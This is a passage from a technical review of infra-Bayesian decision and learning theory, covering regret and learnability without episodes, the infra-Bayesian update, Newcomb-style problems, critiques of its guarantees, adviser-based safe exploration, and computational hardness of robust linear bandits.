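| Half-space surrogates | hidden, after the agent's | $H\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | 0.063 |
| Candidate tables | hidden | $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ | 0.063 |

Ordinary MDPs are a special case of all these problems, so no method can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{HSAK}$, which is 0.002 per episode here. The bounds for surrogates and candidate tables are both about 32 times as large. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a sharper analysis could reduce their bound or whether hidden moves make the problem harder than an ordinary MDP.

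## What can be guaranteed without episodes, and when the environment responds to the agent's policy?

The regret bounds for problems with states all relied on episodes, because a reset limits the damage from a mistake to the rest of one episode. Without resets, a mistake can affect all of the agent's later rewards. The environment may also contain someone who predicts the agent's behaviour, and then its rewards can depend on what it would have done in situations that never arise.

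### Learning in a single lifetime

Let $r_t$ be the reward in round $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. The agent's discounted total is

$$U_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.999$, the first 100 rounds carry 9.5 per cent of the weight, and with $\gamma=0.9999$ they carry 1 per cent. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, any fixed period of exploration costs the agent almost nothing.

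For a hypothesis $\Theta$ and a policy $\pi$, let $\underline E_\Theta^{\pi}[U_\gamma]$ be the lower expectation of this total. The regret of $\pi$ is its shortfall from the best worst-case value:

$$R(\pi,\Theta,\gamma)=\max_{\pi^*}\underline E_\Theta^{\pi^*}[U_\gamma]-\underline E_\Theta^{\pi}[U_\gamma].$$

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a 2020 post on infra-Bayesianism, defines a class of hypotheses as learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, such that $R(\pi_\gamma,\Theta,\gamma)$ tends to 0 as $\gamma\to1$ for every $\Theta$ in the class. If every hypothesis is an ordinary environment, this reduces to the classical definition.

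Learnability is weaker than a regret bound because it doesn't require any particular convergence rate, and the agent may need a much higher $\gamma$ for some hypotheses than for others. A countable class is therefore learnable whenever all its finite subsets are, since the agent can consider more hypotheses as $\gamma$ rises.

Every class of ordinary bandits is learnable, and so is every class of finite-state problems with partly hidden states, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty. In a 2023 review of the theory's guarantees, David Matolcsi reports that Kosoy proved the same for set-valued models of this kind, provided the agent can reach every state whatever nature does within its sets.

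### Heaven or hell

That condition excludes traps. In the standard example, the agent's first action permanently determines its reward. In one environment, going left leads to a reward of 1 in every round, and going right leads to 0. In the other environment, the rewards are reversed.

If the agent goes left with probability $q$, its regret is $1-q$ in the first environment and $q$ in the second. The two regrets add up to 1 for every discount factor, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and no policy can learn this class. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.6 on the first environment can still maximize expected reward by going left, but its regret is 1 if the second environment is the true one.

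Set-valued models don't remove the problem, since ordinary environments are a special case of them. A designer could instead put both environments into a single hypothesis and let nature choose between them. The best worst-case value is then 0.5, which an agent achieves by tossing a coin that nature cannot see. This agent still ends up in hell half the time, and it has zero regret only because the benchmark has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

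### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism assumes that the class is learnable and addresses a different weakness of the classical theory, its need for a complete and correct model. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits may be too complicated for any computer to predict. A credal set can contain every distribution that satisfies the rule about even bits, so the hypothesis is true whatever the odd bits are. If the agent instead averages over the set, it gets a single distribution that also assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. Kosoy describes a Bayesian agent as certain that the world has low computational complexity, because all its hypotheses do.

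In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that ordinary Bayesian prediction with a suitably normalised universal prior learns that the even bits are 0, whatever the odd bits are. Matolcsi notes that it is still an open question whether this kind of learning works when the even bits are 0 only 80 per cent of the time. The theorem concerns a passive predictor, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent whose actions might influence the bits will act well.

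In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis assigns to each complete policy a set of possible distributions over whole histories. Such a hypothesis was first called a "belief function" and later a "law". It must satisfy several technical conditions, such as closedness and convexity. Another condition limits how much the policy's behavior in the distant future can affect what happens now. For example, someone may reward the agent today for what it will do over the next 100 rounds, but not for what it will do forever. This condition guarantees that a best policy exists.

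### An update that keeps the branches not taken

Updating every distribution in a credal set can make an agent abandon its own plan, as the three-colour urn showed. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy (posting as Diffractor and Vanessa) trace the problem to information that this update throws away. They illustrate it with two environments in which the agent sees a coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In "Copy", it earns 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In "Reverse Heads", it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

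Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads, so the agent plans to do that. The table shows the expected reward of the whole plan for each possible response to heads. In each sum, the first number comes from the coin landing heads and the second from its landing tails.

| Response to heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
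| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent clearly prefers to say "tails" in response to heads. If the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent becomes indifferent. The update discards the information that the agent's plan for tails would have earned twice as much in Copy as in Reverse Heads.

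An infra-Bayesian agent keeps this information by holding a set of pairs $(m,b)$ instead of a set of distributions. Here $m$ is a distribution multiplied by a weight, and $b$ is an amount of reward. The value of a payoff $f$ is

$$\min_{(m,b)}\big(m(f)+b\big),$$

where $m(f)$ is the weighted expected payoff. After an observation, $m$ covers only the histories that are still possible, while $b$ holds the expected reward the agent would have received in the others. In the example, each $m$ has weight 0.5, and $b$ is 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads. The agent therefore values the two words at 0.25 and 0.5, as it did before the toss.

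A final step rescales the values. The worst-case total would be 0.25 if the agent earned nothing after heads and 0.75 if it earned 1. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by the gap of 0.5 turns these extremes into 0 and 1. Dividing by the gap corresponds to dividing by the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule.

The same update resolves the three-colour urn. Let $p$ be the chance of black, so yellow has chance $2/3-p$. If both bets pay on yellow, $b$ is $2/3-p$ after the announcement "not yellow". Betting on black is then worth $p+(2/3-p)=2/3$ for every $p$. Betting on red is worth $1/3+(2/3-p)$, which is $1/3$ in the worst case, so the agent keeps its plan to bet on black. If yellow pays nothing, $b$ is 0 and the agent prefers red, again as planned.

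*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that this works for any hypothesis that satisfies the conditions and any observation for which the rescaling doesn't divide by zero. If the agent prefers one continuation to another after the update, it would have preferred the corresponding complete policy beforehand, provided that the two complete policies agree everywhere else. The result doesn't require rectangular sets.

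In exchange, the agent gives up consequentialism. If it had planned, unwisely, to say "heads" when the coin landed tails, $b$ would be 0 for Copy, and the best response to heads would be "heads", whose worst case is 0.25, compared with 0 for "tails". To update correctly, the agent must therefore know what it would have done in every situation that didn't occur. The post describes this requirement as part of a theoretical ideal that real agents don't meet.

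### From a prior to a learning agent

The agent can also put a prior over several set-valued hypotheses. A policy's value is then the prior-weighted average of its worst-case values under each hypothesis. After an observation, the agent reweights each hypothesis by the gap used in the rescaling. If a hypothesis's worst-case value doesn't depend on what happens after the observation, the gap is zero and the hypothesis gets zero weight.

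The main learning result is that if a class is learnable at all, the best policy for any prior that gives every hypothesis positive weight will learn it. The proof is short. Let $\zeta_i$ be the prior weight of hypothesis $\Theta_i$, let $\pi^*_\gamma$ be the best policy for the prior, and let $\pi_\gamma$ be any policy that learns the class. Since $\pi^*_\gamma$ has the lowest average regret,

$$\zeta_i\,R(\pi^*_\gamma,\Theta_i,\gamma)\ \le\ \sum_j\zeta_j\,R(\pi_\gamma,\Theta_j,\gamma).$$

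The right side tends to 0 as $\gamma\to1$, so the regret under each $\Theta_i$ does too. But an average regret of 0.001 still allows the largest possible regret, 1, under a hypothesis with a prior weight of 0.001.

The theorem assumes that the class is learnable, so it does not apply to the heaven and hell example. It also requires the exact best policy for the prior, which is usually intractable to compute.

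Suppose an agent makes one observation of an unknown state and then acts. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that, for any given admissible policy, some generalised credal set makes it the best one. The construction values every policy by its smallest advantage over the given policy across the states. The given policy gets 0, and every policy with different payoffs gets a negative value. Maximising a worst case therefore doesn't rule out much by itself, and an agent's behaviour depends heavily on which hypotheses its designer supplies.

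### A predictor that knows the policy

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A perfect predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The contents of the opaque box therefore depend on the agent's policy, even though the agent's action cannot change them.

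An ordinary environment responds only to the agent's actions, so the designer has to encode dependence on the agent's policy. The designer includes one environment for each possible prediction of the policy and lets nature choose among them. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an infinite reward, which Appel and Kosoy call Nirvana.

| Agent takes | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes | Worst case |
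|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | Nirvana | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Nature minimizes the agent's reward, so it always chooses the correct prediction, and the maximin agent takes one box. Without the added rule, nature could leave the box empty even when the agent takes only that box. The worst case would then be 0 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so the agent would take both.

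The trick with infinite rewards works only if policies are deterministic. An agent that tossed a coin would contradict any definite prediction half the time, so its expected reward would be infinite. Appel and Kosoy therefore treat randomising as the action of consulting a random number generator in the environment. This treatment also covers predictors that can read the generator.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gives a newer encoding that avoids infinities. It measures losses from 0 to 1 and removes probability when the agent contradicts the prediction. The missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so it counts as the best possible outcome.

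One of the post's examples is XOR blackmail. An agent's house has a 1 per cent chance of having termites, which would cost a million dollars. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent's response sends a letter demanding 1,000 dollars only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will refuse.

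An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, so its expected loss is $0.99\cdot1{,}000+10{,}000=10{,}990$ dollars. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when there are termites, and its expected loss is 10,000 dollars. False predictions don't change these worst cases. If nature predicts payment and the agent refuses, the 99 per cent of cases with a letter drop out of the expected loss, and the remaining 1 per cent contributes the same 10,000. If nature predicts refusal and the agent pays, the 1 per cent of cases with a letter drop out, and the others cost nothing. Refusing has the lower worst-case expected loss, so the agent refuses.

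The update matters most in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for 100 dollars if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth $0.5\cdot10{,}000-0.5\cdot100=4{,}950$ dollars on average, and one of refusing is worth 0. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen will refuse. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the value of the tails branch in $b$, so it pays.

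The table compares these choices with those of two standard theories. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the world.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |

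The infra-Bayesian choice has the highest expected reward in every row if we judge complete policies in advance. A defender of causal decision theory would reject that standard, and the mathematics doesn't establish which standard is right.

### When a false prediction stays hidden

The encoding can fail if the agent has no chance to prove a prediction wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent. The small box always holds 1 dollar, and the large box holds 100 dollars only if the predictor expects the agent to take just the large box when it is full. The agent's policy is to do that, but to take both boxes when the large one is empty. Nature can choose the false prediction that the agent always takes both. The large box is then empty, so the agent takes both and gets 1 dollar. It never sees the large box full, so it never contradicts the prediction.

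If the predictor errs with small probability, the large box is sometimes full despite the false prediction, and the agent's choice then exposes the error. With infinite rewards, any positive error probability deters nature from making false predictions. With bounded rewards, nature can still gain by making them for a while. If the error rate is 1 per cent, each false prediction goes unexposed with probability 0.99. Nature's expected gain over all repetitions is therefore at most $1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots=100$ rounds' worth of reward, or 1 per cent of the total over 10,000 rounds.

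*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* offers two ways to handle a perfect predictor. The designer can assign outcomes directly to policies without representing them as a set of environments, or can mark the exposing situation as possible but infinitely unlikely. The paper's general theorem covers any set of policy-dependent environments in which late changes to the policy have uniformly small effects on earlier events. For any such set, there is a hypothesis whose maximin policies are exactly those with the best worst-case expected reward over the set. If the set has one member, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, which philosophers call updateless decision theory.

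The theorem assumes that the designer has included the right hypothesis in the agent's class and that the class as a whole is learnable. Under these assumptions, a low-regret agent that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly must eventually take one box in nearly every round.

### How much do the guarantees rule out?

Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees proved for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might be getting closer to what is needed. His examples show how an agent with vanishing regret can still behave foolishly.

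Suppose action Y always gives 1 less reward than action X and has no other effect. An agent plays Y as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X at the first exception. If its hypothesis class contains only ordinary bandits, this policy has vanishing regret, because random observations soon break the pattern. But in an environment whose observations always alternate, the agent plays Y forever. Adding a hypothesis for that pattern leaves the same problem with other patterns, such as a 1 at every position not divisible by a square above 1 and a 0 elsewhere.

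Set-valued bandits don't exclude the foolish policy either. Suppose each observation of 1 gives the agent a loss of 10, and consider a hypothesis under which nature chooses the observations freely. Nature can make the agent lose an average of 6 per round by alternating, or 10 by always choosing 1. Alternating is therefore never the worst case, so the agent's mistake in responding to it doesn't add to the agent's regret.

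Partial hypotheses do help with the other pattern, even if they describe it only roughly. Suppose the class includes the rule that every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0, with nature free elsewhere. An agent that always plays X then loses at most 6.67 per round, even if nature puts a 1 in all the remaining two thirds of positions. The full pattern has a 1 in about 60.8 per cent of positions, and if it leads the agent to play Y, the agent loses $6.08+1=7.08$ per round. The foolish policy therefore has a regret of about 0.41 per round, so a low-regret agent cannot follow it.

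In Matolcsi's best-known example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns. Its best hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.5 per day if it avoids burns, and each burn reduces the reward by 0.1. If unexplained good luck raises its reward to 0.8 per day, the agent can touch the stove daily and still get 0.7. The guarantee covers only total reward, so good luck can remove the agent's reason to avoid the stove.

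One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything the agent doesn't understand. Matolcsi objects that such a limit needs a time frame. If the limit applies over every stretch of a fixed number of rounds, such as 100, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will refute it. If it applies over the agent's whole discounted lifetime, the hypothesis depends on $\gamma$, and the definition of learnability breaks down. He compares this to a hypothesis that the stove burns the agent $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ times and then turns things to gold. Testing it would take 5,000 burns for $\gamma=0.9999$, and the burns would take up a large share of the agent's effective lifetime however patient it is.

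Matolcsi accepted that the problem may be unavoidable, but he stressed that the agent in his example is no longer exploring, since the stove has already burned it many times. Kosoy agreed that low regret doesn't imply avoiding the stove, but argued that natural algorithms resemble UCB. They repeatedly pick a plausible hypothesis and follow a good policy for it, so such an agent would touch the stove only if that were part of a good policy for some plausible hypothesis. She looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude needless losses after good luck, but found it hard to state one. Two true hypotheses may share no optimal policy, and an action that looks wasteful under one may bring about the good luck under another. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove even after many burns, because it can never rule out that doing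 so has some hidden benefit.

A badly chosen prior can also cause losses when there are no traps. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observations spell out a promise in Morse code: a long reward if the agent first plays Y for a long time. The promise is false, and a larger one follows. If nearly all the prior weight on such messages belongs to hypotheses under which they are true, the agent keeps complying for about 18 per cent of its expected lifetime. This can happen to both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. The example does not contradict the learning theorem, because no hypothesis in the class describes the false messages.

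Kosoy published regret bounds for robust bandits after Matolcsi wrote. Those bounds, and the later ones for robust MDPs, add rates of learning and explicit constants. But they also limit only the shortfall from a worst-case value, so the stove example still applies.

### Advisers, mentors and missing probability

To cope with traps, an agent needs a safe source of information about them. Kosoy's 2019 paper *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* lets the agent delegate some decisions to an adviser. The theorem assumes that the true environment is one of finitely many ordinary MDPs, each with finitely many states and actions. The adviser must never take an action that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve, and must have at least some minimum probability of taking an optimal action in every state. The agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it, but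 delegates when an action might still be a trap. Its regret then tends to 0 as $\gamma\to1$. In the heaven-or-hell problem, one delegated action is enough to identify the environment, because the adviser goes left in one environment and right in the other.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter take a more cautious approach in their 2020 paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their total probability passes a threshold. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over these models. With a higher threshold, it keeps more models and acts more cautiously. Pessimism about which model is true stops an agent from exploring, so this agent sometimes lets a mentor act instead.

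If the true environment is in the class, the value of the agent's policy eventually nearly matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to 0. Under a further assumption about the class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent also avoids causing any kind of event that has never happened before, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Kosoy's agent learns to act nearly optimally even if its adviser is mostly mediocre. Cohen and Hutter guarantee only that their agent will match its mentor, but their theorem doesn't require the mentor to choose optimal actions.

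Cole Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 paper *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers a different kind of ignorance. Some of a universal agent's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, so their probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Researchers commonly interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue that total ignorance about what comes next is an equally natural interpretation, which turns the hypothesis into a credal set. The agent can then value a policy with a Choquet integral, a kind of expectation that here assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. In the newer encoding of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, missing probability counts as the best outcome, because it represents a contradiction that nature must avoid.

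They show that the usual value function of a universal agent is a special case of this approach, and they study how hard the new values are to compute. They also show that the most general values under the death reading are not Choquet integrals of this kind. Their results concern how to value a policy and include no regret bound, so they leave open how an agent with such values would learn.

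## Can these learners be computed, and what have experiments shown?

A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses, but not how long it takes to choose an action. For example, Estimations-to-Decisions optimises over all actions and all remaining models in every round. With $10^{60}$ policies to compare, its regret bound would still hold, but no computer could finish the first round by checking them one at a time.

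### What counts as an efficient learner

Kosoy and Pathak define efficiency for a whole family of robust bandits. Each problem in the family has a written description $\phi$, which lists such things as its dimensions and the coefficients of its reward. Let $|\phi|$ be the length of this description. A learner is computationally efficient if it runs in time polynomial in $|\phi|$ and $T$, and its regret satisfies

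$$R_T\le\text{poly}(|\phi|)\;T^{1-\alpha}$$

for some fixed $\alpha>0$.

Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than $T$ would leave a loophole known as Pitt's delaying trick. Suppose an algorithm needs $2^n$ steps per round on a problem of size $n$. A learner that knows $T$ can play an arbitrary arm throughout if $T<2^n$ and run the slow algorithm otherwise. The slow algorithm then runs only when $2^n$ is at most $T$, so its running time counts as polynomial in $T$. For any one problem, regret eventually grows more slowly than $T$, but if $n=50$, the agent learns nothing in any run shorter than about $10^{15}$ rounds. The definition excludes this learner because its regret just before that point may be about $10^{15}$, whereas a bound such as $n^3\sqrt T$ would allow only about $4\times10^{12}$.

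### Balls, linear rewards and shifting flats

In the case that Kosoy and Pathak solve, the arms $x$ form a Euclidean ball and so do the outcomes $y$. (In two dimensions a ball is a disc.) The reward is linear, $r(x,y)=a\cdot x+b\cdot y$. Each hypothesis requires the mean outcome $\bar y$ to satisfy

$$C\bar y+Bx+d=0,$$

where the agent doesn't know the matrices $B$ and $C$ or the vector $d$. Nature may choose any distribution whose mean solves these equations. Changing the arm shifts the flat of solutions but doesn't turn it, because $C$ is the same for every arm. In Kosoy's original class, the coefficients of the outcome could depend on the arm in any continuous way. The flats must also stay away from tangency to the outcome ball, so the sine parameter has a positive lower limit. The description $\phi$ grows in proportion to the inverse of this limit, which means that a nearly tangent problem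 counts as a large one.

For a small example, let the arm $x$ be a number between −1 and 1, let the outcome $(y_1,y_2)$ be a point in a disc of radius 1, and let the reward be $y_1+y_2$. The true hypothesis is $\bar y_1=0.6x$, and nature chooses $\bar y_2$. At $x=1$, $\bar y_2$ can be anything from −0.8 to 0.8, so the worst-case reward is −0.2. The best arm is $x=1$; the worst-case reward is −1 at $x=0$ and −1.4 at $x=-1$. The sine parameter is 0.8.

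The city and the doctor don't fit this case. The city's outcomes fill a cube, and its reward multiplies waiting times by numbers of trips. The doctor's mean outcomes are lists of probabilities, which form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

### Learning by stretching an ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simpler learner whose regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. It combines an arm and an outcome into one vector $w=(1,x,y)$. With the mean outcome in place of $y$, the unknown equations require $w$ to lie in a fixed subspace. In the example, this subspace contains the vectors whose third entry is 0.6 times the second.

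The learner keeps an ellipsoid of vectors that it treats as plausible,

$$\{w:\ w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w\le1\},$$

where $V$ is a matrix that determines the ellipsoid's shape. At first the ellipsoid is a tiny ball of radius $1/\sqrt n$. The learner then plays in blocks of $n$ rounds:

1. For each arm $x$, it treats an outcome $y$ as plausible if $(1,x,y)$ lies in the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no plausible outcome, it picks that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best worst-case reward over the plausible outcomes.
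3. It plays this arm $n$ times and computes the average outcome $\bar y$.
4. If $\bar w=(1,x,\bar y)$ lies outside the ellipsoid, it adds $\bar w\bar w^{\mathsf T}$ to $V$, which stretches the ellipsoid far enough to include $\bar w$.

IUCB starts with every hypothesis and discards those that fit the data badly. This learner instead starts with almost no plausible outcomes and adds more as it observes them. It is optimistic because an outcome it hasn't yet added cannot lower an arm's worst case.

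As in IUCB, repeating one arm makes the average outcome satisfy the equations up to noise, which here is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The ellipsoid therefore never extends much further than $1/\sqrt n$ from the true subspace. If a block ends without an update, its average outcome was plausible. The average reward was then at least the optimistic worst case, up to an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the block adds at most about $\sqrt n$ to the regret.

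A block that does cause an update may cost as much as order $n$, but there can't be many of them. Each update multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by more than $\sqrt2$, which limits the number of updates to about $q(4+2\log_2 n)$, where $q$ is the number of entries in $w$. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is of order

$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

and $n=T^{2/3}$ gives the best balance. In the example $q=4$. Over a billion rounds there are 1,000 blocks, of which at most 176 cause an update. Over a million rounds there are only 100 blocks and the same formula allows 123 updates, so it provides no useful limit.

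### Finding the best arm quickly

The hardest computation is finding the arm whose worst plausible outcome is best. For a fixed arm $x$, finding the worst outcome is a convex minimisation problem over the intersection of a ball and an ellipsoid. Duality turns this minimum into a maximum over an extra vector $z$, so the learner can maximise over $x$ and $z$ together.

The combined problem isn't convex, because it contains a product of $x$ and part of $z$. But it has only nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. In 2016 Daniel Bienstock gave an algorithm for problems with a quadratic objective and a fixed number of quadratic constraints, at least one of which defines a bounded ellipsoid. The algorithm finds a solution within any error $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in the size of the problem and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The learner can therefore set $\varepsilon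 = 1/T$ in each round, which adds at most 1 to its total regret.

The number of constraints depends on the shape of the sets. One quadratic inequality describes a ball in any dimension, but a cube needs two inequalities for each dimension, so with cubes the number of constraints would grow with the dimension.

### From $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$

The simpler learner wastes rounds because it always finishes a block, even if the outcomes soon show that its ellipsoid is badly wrong. The faster learner has no fixed block length. It also replaces the sharp boundary of the ellipsoid with a penalty. Let $p(x,y)=w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w$, which is large when $(1,x,y)$ is unlike anything the learner has seen. The learner picks the arm with the highest score

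$$\min_{y}\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\big],$$

where $y$ ranges over the whole outcome ball and $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt T$.

The learner plays this arm until $n\,p(x,\bar y)\ge1$, where $n$ is the number of pulls in the block. The more surprising the average, the sooner the block ends. The learner then adds $n\,\bar w\bar w^{\mathsf T}$ to $V$, which gives more influence to longer blocks because their averages contain less noise.

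Ignoring logarithms, a block of $n$ rounds now adds at most order $\lambda+n/\lambda$ to the regret. The number of blocks grows only as $\log T$, and in the example the learner completes at most 79 in a million rounds. The total regret is therefore at most about $\lambda+T/\lambda$, which is of order $\sqrt T$ when $\lambda$ is of order $\sqrt T$. The learner chooses an arm only at the start of each block, by solving a problem with six quadratic constraints.

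With its other factors, the bound is of order

$$\Big(q+\big(1+\tfrac1{\text{sine}}\big)^2\|b\|^2\,q\,d_D\Big)\sqrt T,$$

where $d_D$ is the dimension of the outcome ball after rescaling it to radius 1. The number $R$ from IUCB's bound is absent. In the example that showed why $R$ matters, the arm changed the coefficient of the outcome, which the equations here don't allow.

The rate $\sqrt T$ is again the best possible, but the constants are very large. Even in the small example, the explicit bound exceeds the largest possible loss for more than the first 500 billion rounds. The theorem therefore shows that the problem is tractable in principle, but Kosoy and Pathak did not run the algorithm to see how it performs. They disclose that GPT-6 Astra, an AI model, improved the rate from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$, and that AI models drafted the appendix proofs from the researchers' notes.

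### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several modest generalisations are NP-hard, like planning in robust MDPs with non-rectangular sets. The proofs are based on two well-known hard problems about networks, MAX-CUT and CLIQUE. MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. CLIQUE is the problem of deciding whether some $k$ points are all linked to one another.

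| Change to the tractable case | Hard problem it can represent |
|---|---|
| The outcomes form a simplex | MAX-CUT |
| The arms form a polytope, such as a cube | MAX-CUT |
| The outcome's coefficients depend linearly on the arm | CLIQUE |

In all three cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find its best arm unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. Learning must then be hard too, because one can use a learner to plan. To do this, one runs the learner against a simulated nature that always picks nearly the worst outcome the known hypothesis allows, then takes the arm from a randomly chosen round. If the learner's average regret is small, this arm is probably close to the best.

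The proof for a cube of arms shows how a network can appear in a bandit. Suppose the network has $m$ links. An arm assigns each point $i$ a number $x_i$ between −1 and 1. The outcome is a point in a ball, with one coordinate $u_{ij}$ for every link and one further coordinate $s$, which is the reward. The true hypothesis fixes the mean of each $u_{ij}$ at $(x_i-x_j)/4m$ and leaves $s$ to nature. Because the mean outcome has to stay inside the ball, the worst that nature can do is

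$$s=-\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{16m^2}\sum_{\text{links }ij}(x_i-x_j)^2}.$$

The agent maximises the sum, which is convex in each $x_i$ and so reaches its maximum when every $x_i$ is 1 or −1. These values divide the points into two groups, and each link between the groups adds 4 to the sum, so the best arm is a maximum cut. For a triangle, the best cut separates one point from the other two and crosses two links. This gives a worst-case reward of about −0.972, compared with −0.986 if a cut could cross only one. If the arms formed a ball instead of a cube, maximising the same sum would mean finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is easy.

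This difficulty does not arise when the arms form a simplex and the outcomes form a ball. An arm inside the simplex is never better than randomising over the corners, so the agent can run Exp3 with one arm for each corner.

The third case in the table is more damaging for the general theory because it is still in Kosoy's original class of robust linear bandits. In the problems that the proof constructs, each arm has only one possible mean outcome, so nature has no meaningful choice, and the sine parameter is above 0.88. The difficulty comes from the shape of the reward as a function of the arm, not from Knightian uncertainty. IUCB therefore cannot have an efficient version that covers its whole class, unless NP problems are much easier than most computer scientists believe.

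Learning can be computationally hard even when planning is easy. Suppose each hypothesis specifies a secret group of $k$ points out of $n$ and guarantees a score of 1 for every pair inside that group. Nature may give any other pair a score between 0 and 1. An arm is also a group of $k$ points, and its reward is the average score of its pairs. An agent that knows the secret group can just play it. Now suppose nature shows the same network in every round, with a score of 1 for each linked pair and 0 for each unlinked pair. These scores are consistent with every group of $k$ points that are all linked to each other, so a learner with low regret has to find such a group, which means solving CLIQUE. An agent with unlimited computing power could find one after the first round, so the difficulty is in the computation and not in a lack of data.

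These results concern the hardest problems as the dimensions grow. They don't rule out an agent solving small problems, such as the doctor's, where the three symptoms have only eight possible combinations.

Knowing the credal set in advance can also help. In smoothed online learning, nature must draw each outcome from a distribution whose density never exceeds a fixed limit. Kosoy and Pathak note that the allowed distributions form a credal set, and that Haghtalab and co-authors gave efficient learners for this problem in 2022. Those learners are given the set, however, and rely on a subroutine that optimises over the hypothesis class. There is still no polynomial-time version of Appel and Kosoy's method for the episodic robust MDPs they study, where the agent must learn the sets.

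### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. The agent represents its beliefs as a set of pairs $(m,b)$, where $m$ is a weighted distribution and $b$ is an amount of reward. It stores only the set's corner points, since these determine every worst case. It can either average hypotheses using prior weights or leave them unweighted and use the worst one. In each round it compares a finite list of policies, follows the one with the best worst case, and applies the infra-Bayesian update.

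As a check, they gave the agent an ordinary Bayesian prior in four two-armed bandits. It made exactly the same choices and had exactly the same regret as a Bayesian agent run with the same random seeds.

The first test of Knightian uncertainty used two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Each Bayesian agent used for comparison was certain of one corner of the allowed region, where each arm's chance is at its minimum or maximum. Arm 1 is better at only one corner, where the chances are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. Aryal and colleagues simulated a single run of the worst case for each agent and measured regret against the better arm. The expected regret per round is at most 0.3 for always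 pulling arm 2, reached when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, and at most 0.5 for always pulling arm 1, reached when they are 0.3 and 0.8.

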